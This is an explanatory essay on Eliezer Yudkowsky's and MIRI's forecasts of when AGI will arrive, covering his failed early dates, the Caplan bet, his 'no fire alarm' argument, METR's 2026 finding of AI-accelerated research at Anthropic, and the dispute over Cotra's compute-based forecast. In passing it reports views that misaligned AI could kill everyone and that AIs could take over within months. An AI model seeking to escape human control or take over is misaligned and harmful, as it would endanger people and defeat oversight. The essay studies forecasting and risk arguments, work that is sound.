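# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on when AGI will arrive

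## What dates has Yudkowsky given, and why did he stop?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who argues that artificial intelligence is likely to end human life. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* of it says he originally set out to build a superhuman mind, came to think such a mind could be deadly, and turned to safety research and to warning people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the building phase to 1998–2002, when he wrote design documents for a superhuman AI and work began on Flare, a programming language meant to help create it.

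Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that humans can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the term MIRI now prefers, means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all of that work. In his early writing, Yudkowsky mostly used the term "Singularity", by which he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. A person's timeline is how long they expect it to take until AGI or ASI exists. A point estimate names a single year, while a median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster can give a median and still be very uncertain about the year.

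Yudkowsky thinks nobody can say which year AGI will arrive, and he declines to name one. He also speaks as if little time is left. These positions can be consistent, since a person may be unable to choose between five years and twenty-five and find both alarming. But it is still unclear when he expects AGI, a question he used to answer freely.

### Forecasts of 1999 to 2002

Yudkowsky's earliest dates come from futurist mailing lists and from essays he put online at about the age of twenty. At that time, nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, worried him more than AI did. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody quickly succeeded in AI first. In a follow-up message, *Re: Major Technologies*, he wrote that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He thought the most likely outcomes were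 "grey goo", meaning runaway machines that consume the Earth, and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He gave no dates for these outcomes and called nanotechnology a wild card that might arrive at any time or never.

An essay Yudkowsky last revised around the same time does contain a date. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022), a critical post by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes the passage. In it, Yudkowsky recalls a graph of the smallest thing engineers can manipulate, which reaches the scale of atoms around 2035. He sets the graph aside because new microscopes had already moved single atoms. He reports that Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, was giving 2013, and offers his own guess of "no later than 2010".

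The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) turned this into a claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But Yudkowsky's guess was about when the technology would arrive. The essay sets no year for the destruction and even allows for several rounds of war and recovery first. Still, he thought deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty", and his best guess was that matters would reach a crisis soon. His forecast for the technology's arrival did fail.

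His AI dates are harder to score, because he had several at once and they were a mix of estimates, hopes and deadlines. In September 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Singularity?* that AI researchers would need until 2020 if he was "not running things", and added that he would like to have it done by 2005. The next month, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a "hoped-for timeline" in *The next 100 months*. In it, the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, announces in July 2007 that it is testing an AI. On 1 January 2000, his announcement of *The Plan to Singularity* gave a target date of 2010, assuming that work began soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) itself preferred 2005 and explained that the target was "not the most likely date". It was a deadline, the point by which he thought a self-improving AI had to exist to beat nanotechnology.

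A year later the dates had become forecasts. A correspondent complained that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, answered that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was now "ridiculously far beyond" the expected point. His main reason was that he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also concluded that the brain needs its parallel power only because neurons are slow, firing about 200 times a second, and that a fast chip could do the same work one step after another. This cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Nanotechnology had also moved faster than he expected. Finally, he was now estimating a different date, the one by which he would have to act if he wanted to act before the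 Singularity.

Garfinkel quotes another forecast from 2001, that the institute's AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 in *Re: When Singularity?* in January 2002, and called 2008 to 2015 more likely. His correspondent also remembered a prediction of 2006, but Yudkowsky did not. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 had been his real guess, and that he had widened it at both ends until a date outside the range seemed unlikely.

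No AGI existed by 2020, so both the narrow and the wide range were wrong. These were largely forecasts about his own project, and his main error was his confidence that he knew how to build AGI. He was still making the argument about slow neurons twenty years later, with almost the same illustration of a spreadsheet on a very slow processor, but by then he would not use it to predict a year.

### The medians of 2013

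In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a MIRI report on how quickly a self-improving AI could gain ability, Yudkowsky still gave a median date. He wrote that even an "I don't know" has to correspond to some probability distribution over decades. His median was "more like 2035", and that of Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher, was "more like 2080". Neither man thought he could predict even the decade, but Yudkowsky mentioned the numbers because the gap seemed too large to ignore.

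A reader then asked whether there was an explicit calculation behind 2035. The reply was evidently Yudkowsky's too, since the writer offered to edit the report. He gave no calculation, but suggested removing both dates from the report and saying only that the medians were 45 years apart. He called trying to time an intelligence explosion "a huge distraction", though also an important probability distribution. In the report he admits that his model made only vague qualitative predictions, and that he lacked the data for figures like the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of future growth rates. The 2035 median therefore looks like a judgement rather than the output of a model.

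The reader pressed the point, arguing that the calculation should be open to scrutiny somewhere, since Yudkowsky had mentioned that the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, an allied organisation that teaches reasoning skills. This is a good objection, and it also applies to his later silence. A forecaster can keep basing decisions on a median date after he stops publishing it, and outsiders then cannot check it.

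### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet that looks like a forecast. He bet Caplan, an economist known for winning his public bets, that AI outside human control would end the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface on that day. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that one other person, Greg Colburn, has since taken the same terms, for $250 against $500.

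Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reads the bet as 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Even taken seriously, it does not pin down a number. Suppose Yudkowsky cared only about the money and could otherwise borrow at a real interest rate r. Over the thirteen years of the bet he breaks even when the probability p that AI ends the world in time satisfies

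100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13.

At an interest rate of zero, p is 50%. It falls to about 35% at a rate of 2%, and to roughly zero at 5.5%, because at 5.5% money doubles in thirteen years anyway. Caplan made the same observation, and wrote that he was mainly betting on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the arrangement differed from any other loan.

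Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment under the post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets. So Yudkowsky asked him to bet on the end of the world, jokingly hoping that Caplan's luck would prevent it. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". But when he imagined what to ask for, his gut feeling in 2017 was that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably request.

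Another commenter under the post, "entirelyuseless", described an older bet with Yudkowsky. The commenter paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. The bet has no date. Yudkowsky gave odds of a hundred to one on what superintelligence would do, compared with the two to one he offered on the year, which he called half a joke.

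### His reasons for naming no year

By December 2021 he had stopped giving even a median. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay in dialogue form that mainly attacks attempts to calculate AGI's arrival from trends, explains why in a passage near the end. He considers the naming of particular years harmful to thinking. He has avoided translating his intuitions into probabilities because he fears that the verbalised numbers would be stupider than the intuitions. And in his experience timelines are bad for a person's mental health, and other people seem to him to have less resistance than he does. Then comes a concession. His outward behaviour, he admits, "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". The comparison year was not arbitrary: the forecast he was attacking, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave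 even odds of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution by 2052. (MIRI, as an organisation, did publish ranges of its own in 2025.)

Yudkowsky limits what he says about when AGI will arrive, but he does have an expectation, and he lets readers infer one bound on it. He doesn't explain at length how giving dates harms thinking. He probably means something like the distraction he complained of in 2013, when a reader asked questions about a single parenthesis containing two dates.

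His distrust of turning intuitions into stated numbers is easier to defend, and his own history supports it. In 2002 he widened an intuition into a respectable-looking range and was still wrong. Yet the 2021 essay also advises people who cannot find a sharper model to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty. Yudkowsky does not publish such a distribution himself, so nobody can score his forecast.

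The concern for mental health has no bearing on whether a date would be accurate. It is also hard to reconcile with the "Death with Dignity" post he published a few months later, in 2022, which Garfinkel reads as giving misaligned AI a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone. Leaving out the year does little to reassure a reader frightened by that message.

### Whether the early misses discredit him

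Garfinkel wrote his post in response to "Death with Dignity". He argues that Yudkowsky has a habit of dramatic and overconfident prediction, and that people should give his risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's two clearest examples are the nanotechnology guess and the plan to build AGI by about 2010. He said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked, and later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. When one commenter likened the nanotechnology case to a dumb high-school essay, Garfinkel defended the example. He replied that few people of twenty decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

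In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people without one mostly haven't made big claims. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually innovative thinker is different from having reliable probabilities. Ngo's point is a reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but Garfinkel's is stronger on dates, because calibration matters when someone predicts a date.

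The direction of his errors is less clear. Around 2000 he expected far too much of his own project, but in 2016 he expected too little of DeepMind's AlphaGo and lost money on it. These errors are a reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to think that AGI must be further off than he believes.

Other people also defend Yudkowsky by saying that he learned from his failed forecasts and stopped giving dates. This is plausible and fits the chronology, but there is no good evidence that he has said it himself. The reasons he gave in 2021 do not include the failed dates. He has told readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name, but that disavows his old opinions in general, and he made his January 2002 forecast just after the cutoff. Garfinkel, who had not read everything, found that Yudkowsky's writing about his early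 mistakes dealt with why he took so long to see the danger of misaligned AI, and not with the forecasts.

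## Will there be a clear sign that AGI is near?

Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of a running AGI would convince everybody that AGI was near, and that people who waited for one would probably wait until it was too late to help much. His silence about dates therefore matters more than it would if some visible event were going to give a few years' warning. He made the prediction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017, nine months after his bet with Caplan. He was responding to an argument people sometimes made in the 2010s, that AGI was too distant for useful safety work and the work could wait until AGI was closer.

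### The smoke-filled room

The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They gave students a questionnaire to complete in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, the student responded only 10% of the time.

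If each student in a group of three had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, sees only calm faces, and does not respond.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that the purpose of a fire alarm is to create common knowledge. When it rings, everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that the others know it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He says smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire, and he cannot remember ever hearing an alarm that turned out to be for a real fire, yet people hesitate over smoke and leave when an alarm rings. A fire alarm for AGI would be a signal that made it common knowledge that AGI was near and made it socially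 safe to act on that. Yudkowsky expects there to be signs that AGI is near, but he thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

### Five arguments against waiting

The first argument, which Yudkowsky borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, applies even if AGI is far away. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone who believed nothing could be done yet should at least have a schedule of what to do later, or be alarmed at not having one.

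Yudkowsky gives two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. But he argues that the thought behind such statements, "I don't see how to do the thing", feels the same whether the achievement is two years away or fifty.

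Most people also know less than Fermi did. An invention arrives when the best-informed people have all the knowledge it requires, so the average researcher's sense of its difficulty is poor evidence about the date. Fermi could see the first reactor coming three months before it ran because he knew about all the relevant work. A physicist outside the project could still have thought it was fifty years away when it was already running. Yudkowsky concludes that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and that people without access to the leading project should not expect to make them at all.

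The fourth argument concerns tools. Researchers who find current systems hard to build tend to assume that they will stay hard to build. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a graduate student's week of work with neural networks to match everything the field could do at that time. The most common answer was five. Engineers at the frontier will always find the job hard, because companies don't pay large salaries for easy work, so the work starting to feel easy can't serve as the alarm.

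Finally, he thinks most confident forecasts aren't based on a model. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not be done within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems were then scoring between 50 and 60%, and within months one reached about 70%. The prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but it had a year left to run. He argues that anyone who can rule out accomplishments over the next ten years should find it easier to name some that can't be done in two.

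His other evidence is a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 responses. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. They asked others, chosen at random, when machines could do the same for every occupation. This means almost the same thing, but the combined forecast took 121 years to reach a 50% chance. Yudkowsky's explanation is that respondents had no way to make such an estimate but knew which answer sounded respectable.

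One of the survey's narrower forecasts has since proved much too late, which is the direction of error he would have expected. Respondents thought machines were nearly fifty years from doing original high-level mathematical research. Nine years later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) mentions in passing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. But the respondents had also given a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2026, so their overall forecast allowed for earlier dates than its median suggests.

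### Expecting AGI soon without a date

The best forecasters, Yudkowsky suggests, probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when an invention was a day away and when it was decades away. This sounds like an evasion, but a simple model shows how it can be reasonable. Suppose AGI has the same probability p of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived yet. The chance that it arrives within n years is then

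1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 10%, the chance that AGI has arrived is 47% after six years and 52% after seven, so the median falls in the seventh year. The average wait is 1/p, or ten years. The spread is wide, with a 10% chance that AGI comes in the first year and almost a 10% chance that it still hasn't come after 22 years. The most likely single year is always the next one, at only 10%.

In this model, there is a 59% chance that five years pass without AGI. If that happens, the median is again in the seventh year from the new starting point, so the forecast date is five years later than before, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A commenter on the essay gave the example of someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. That person expects twenty more rolls at the start, and still expects twenty more just before the 1 appears.

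Yudkowsky does not give this model in the essay, and it can't prove his case. It leaves no room for a warning, because the yearly chance of AGI, p, never changes. It also treats p as known. Suppose a forecaster instead thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The chance of AGI in the first year is then 11%. After five years without AGI, the probability that p is 20% falls from 50% to about 27%, and the chance of AGI in the following year falls to about 7%. For someone unsure of p, uneventful years are therefore evidence that AGI is further off, and that person needs other evidence that raises the estimate to keep saying "soon" with the same confidence.

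In 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as evidence that existing techniques would go further than expected, because it seemed to him to use fairly general methods. He thought Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had mostly shown that chess was easier than people believed. He added that neither he nor anyone else knew whether a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI.

### Replies to the essay

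The historical argument is the weakest of the five. Wright and Fermi are two cases picked in hindsight, and both concern inventions that came sooner than expected. They show that an expert can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens. Finding that out would require collecting many expert predictions like "fifty years" and counting how many came true. Fermi's mistake is also milder than it sounds, since a person who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. Yudkowsky can still say that "I don't see how to do it" is weak evidence that AGI is far off, but two anecdotes can't establish more than that.

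Yudkowsky's reading of the survey also has a problem. A commenter pointed out that the respondents who gave the 121-year answer had first estimated dates for several particular occupations, then for one they expected machines to take over especially late, and finally for all occupations. Anyone trying to be consistent would have put the date for all occupations later than the others. The design of the questionnaire therefore explains the gap better than social pressure does. The same commenter still thought the gap was strong evidence that respondents had not spent even five minutes thinking about the question. This leaves Yudkowsky's claim that there was no model behind the numbers intact but removes most of the support for his claim about respectable answers.

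In her reply, Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of AI, did not dispute that there would be no fire alarm, and she thought some useful safety research was already under way. She objected to the argument from the best-informed. Secret work could always be far ahead of published work, but new papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not expect if the hidden research were much better. She thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did because progress on benchmarks seemed to come mainly from more computing power, systems were very poor at applying what they learned from one problem to another, and she believed that general intelligence would need new concepts. She was confident that strong AI would not arrive in five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017.

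Her prediction has held so far, with about a year left on the longer horizon. She also admitted that when people pressed her for dates, her numbers contradicted each other. Yudkowsky was complaining about something close to this, but it doesn't make her reasons worthless. Another commenter said, more generally, that someone who knows too little about the field to make good two-year predictions can still make meaningful long-range ones, though they will be worse.

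Others questioned the metaphor. One commenter suggested that people obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them to, in which case researchers could pick a milestone in advance and practise responding to it. Grace later argued in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups can escape this kind of paralysis in other ways. Yudkowsky has to accept some version of this, since he was asking readers to act without an alarm.

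### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best candidate for an alarm so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November 2026. It estimates that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. It also interviewed roughly fifteen staff members, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

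The cause of the acceleration matters more than its speed, because if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the process can feed on itself. This is called recursive self-improvement. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

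These findings are uncertain. As Lorica notes, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

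People can disagree about whether an alarm has gone off even when its trigger was written down in advance. Anthropic's safety policy contains something like an alarm, a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, which means roughly doubling the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Yudkowsky attacked, now works at METR, though not on this assessment. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

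Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double in speed. Overall progress comes from training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old path, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

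The assumption about experiments is open to challenge. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In his main model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. When he accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

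### The forecasts of November 2026

The assessment led forecasters to change their predictions substantially within a few days. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might progress up to the end of 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed.

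Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human research team without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

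The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further. He now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but says that current AIs are still worse than humans at almost everything, and that the system which solves Millennium Prize problems cannot edit his videos. One of his readers, who uses AI at work every day, told him this was "not what I am seeing at all". Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that when AGI was near, people would still be judging how far away it was by their own daily trouble with the technology.

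### Whether the alarm has rung

One of the two parts of Yudkowsky's prediction now looks wrong. He expected that people would fear looking foolish if they called AGI imminent, and that heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In July 2026, hundreds of economists signed an open letter, along with executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that institutions must act now. The letter is mainly about jobs and living standards, but its signatories were clearly not afraid of seeming alarmist about the pace of AI. That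 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry to slow down.

Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would find it acceptable to say AGI was perhaps ten years off. Nobody can check this until AGI arrives, because only then will it be clear whether 2025 was very soon before the end. He was less careful when he treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as more or less the same thing as an AGI. ChatGPT showed that the two were different, since many people found it smart to talk to but few of them concluded that AGI had arrived.

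The other part of the prediction, that there would be no agreement, has held up better. Well-informed people who read the same assessment disagree about its cause, and their dates run from 2027 to 2030 and beyond. But Yudkowsky set a very strict standard when he asked for a sign that everyone knows and agrees on. Real fire alarms don't meet it either, and one commenter on his essay admitted to ignoring them as a rule. By a looser standard, the assessment did work somewhat like an alarm. Mowshowitz complains that it told people little they couldn't have learned months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI said about themselves, and asks why they needed METR to believe it. Yudkowsky's own account of fire alarms suggests that people had already seen the evidence, but the assessment let them see each other reacting to it.

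The new forecasts also challenge him less than they may appear to. He allowed that someone with access to the leading project might predict a breakthrough a year or two ahead, as Fermi could in his last months of work. A forecast for 2027 based on data from inside Anthropic is within that limit. But METR's access was incomplete, and most other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, worked from a public version with much of the best evidence removed.

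## Can the arrival of AGI be calculated from trends?

Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by extrapolating from quantities that have grown steadily, such as the computing power that companies can afford. Yudkowsky argued with several of them in autumn 2021, in a series of online chats that MIRI published almost unedited. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the participants included Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI.

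Much of the discussion was about how hard it would be to give a powerful AI the goals its makers intend, but two of the disputes were about timing. Yudkowsky criticized the method behind Cotra's forecast, and he and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly enough to forecast from trends.

### How Cotra got a date from computing power

In her 2020 report on transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to afford it. Nobody knows how much computation it would take, so she made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Others estimated the computation needed to train an artificial neural network comparable to a human brain, based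 on the network's size and the number of examples it would need. These estimates also depended on whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years.

She weighted the anchors and combined them with projections of spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Let T be the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, C the number in today's largest training run, and g the factor by which effective computing power grows each year. The wait in years is then

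n = log(T / C) / log(g).

GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra thought 10^35 had about an even chance of being enough to train AGI with 2020 methods. If it is enough, and effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, AGI would arrive about 22 years after GPT-3, in 2042. Cotra's full model gives a later median, partly because spending growth slows over time in that model.

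### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky does not dispute the curve for hardware. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about algorithms and cognition, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. If H(t) is the computing power available in year t, K(t) is the state of knowledge and R(K) is the requirement, AGI becomes possible when

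H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will come because H rises over time and R falls as people learn more, so the two must eventually meet. But only H can be graphed, and a careful estimate of H can't make up for not knowing the rest. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

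Yudkowsky's main historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec studied how much computation the retina does and estimated that a whole brain does about 10^13 operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and they did in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec also predicted strong AI "somewhere around 2010", but it did not arrive.

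Yudkowsky thinks that later versions of the method, including Cotra's, repeat this mistake with a different biological quantity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily with power consumption and had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like wattages. He thought computation came much closer to passing that test. This answers the analogy well, but it doesn't supply the missing graph of knowledge.

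Yudkowsky also questioned Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. He calculated that, at that rate, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only starting to train networks more than a few layers deep. He did not run the experiment, but this is the easiest of his objections to check because it concerns a single number.

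He gave more space to "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which Cotra's median fits closely. But Karnofsky pointed out that people who had studied her report held medians ranging from under 15 years to his own 40, so the method did not always lead to an estimate of thirty years.

### Why he thought the 2050s were too late

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late, as his admission of a median before 2050 implies. In his dialogue, a character called OpenPhil asks how he can know which way the calculation errs if it carries no information about the date. OpenPhil adds that if the calculation is an upper limit that future discoveries will lower, it does carry information. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He says the calculation provides very little information about when AGI will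 arrive, and that Cotra's dates are too late on his own, quite different model.

These claims are consistent, but the second needs its own argument, and Yudkowsky only outlines one. He says that either deep learning, the method behind current AI, reaches AGI before the 2050s, or people looking for a cheaper method will find one by then. This leaves out the possibility that deep learning stalls and nothing replaces it for thirty years. He considers that unlikely because three decades is a long time in an intensively researched field. But this is a judgement about how fast knowledge grows, which he had just said nobody could graph. He admits that he is much more confident that another big change of method will come than he is about when.

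Yudkowsky has a better answer to people who say that a humble forecaster should move towards a later date. A forecast whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away spreads its probability extremely widely, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Being more uncertain therefore doesn't automatically make later dates more reasonable.

### Replies to his critique

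Karnofsky's main reply, which MIRI summarises in its index of the conversations, was that Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to AGI would become affordable, without assuming that AGI would come from deep learning. If somebody found a cheaper route first, AGI would arrive sooner, so Karnofsky treated her dates as a soft upper limit. Cotra's report does contain this argument, but it also recommends reading the results as a rough central estimate, because other considerations pointed to later dates. Karnofsky's own median, about 2060, was later than hers. Yudkowsky therefore had grounds for treating 2052 as a best guess.

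The upper limit also holds only if the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky suspected it would not, and that a brain-sized GPT-3 trained with 2021 methods would stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design, refined over decades, was a strong contender.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman defended the attention to hardware. He wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few, and that hardware explained more of the progress. He favoured a model with computing power, labour and time as inputs, with most of the effort going into computing power. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces a growing stock of better algorithms. She asked whether anyone could match AlphaGo or GPT-3 by running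 much older methods on more hardware.

Christiano had commissioned experiments on chess programs that partly answer her. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship for about a fiftieth of what the actual winner spent on computing, and with modern hardware, for far less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore looks more important for matching a 1995 program, but software looks more important for matching a 2015 program, because the old programs could not reach that level at any practical scale. This supports Shulman's view of what has driven progress, but also Yudkowsky's position, because there is no fixed rate at which computing power can substitute for knowledge.

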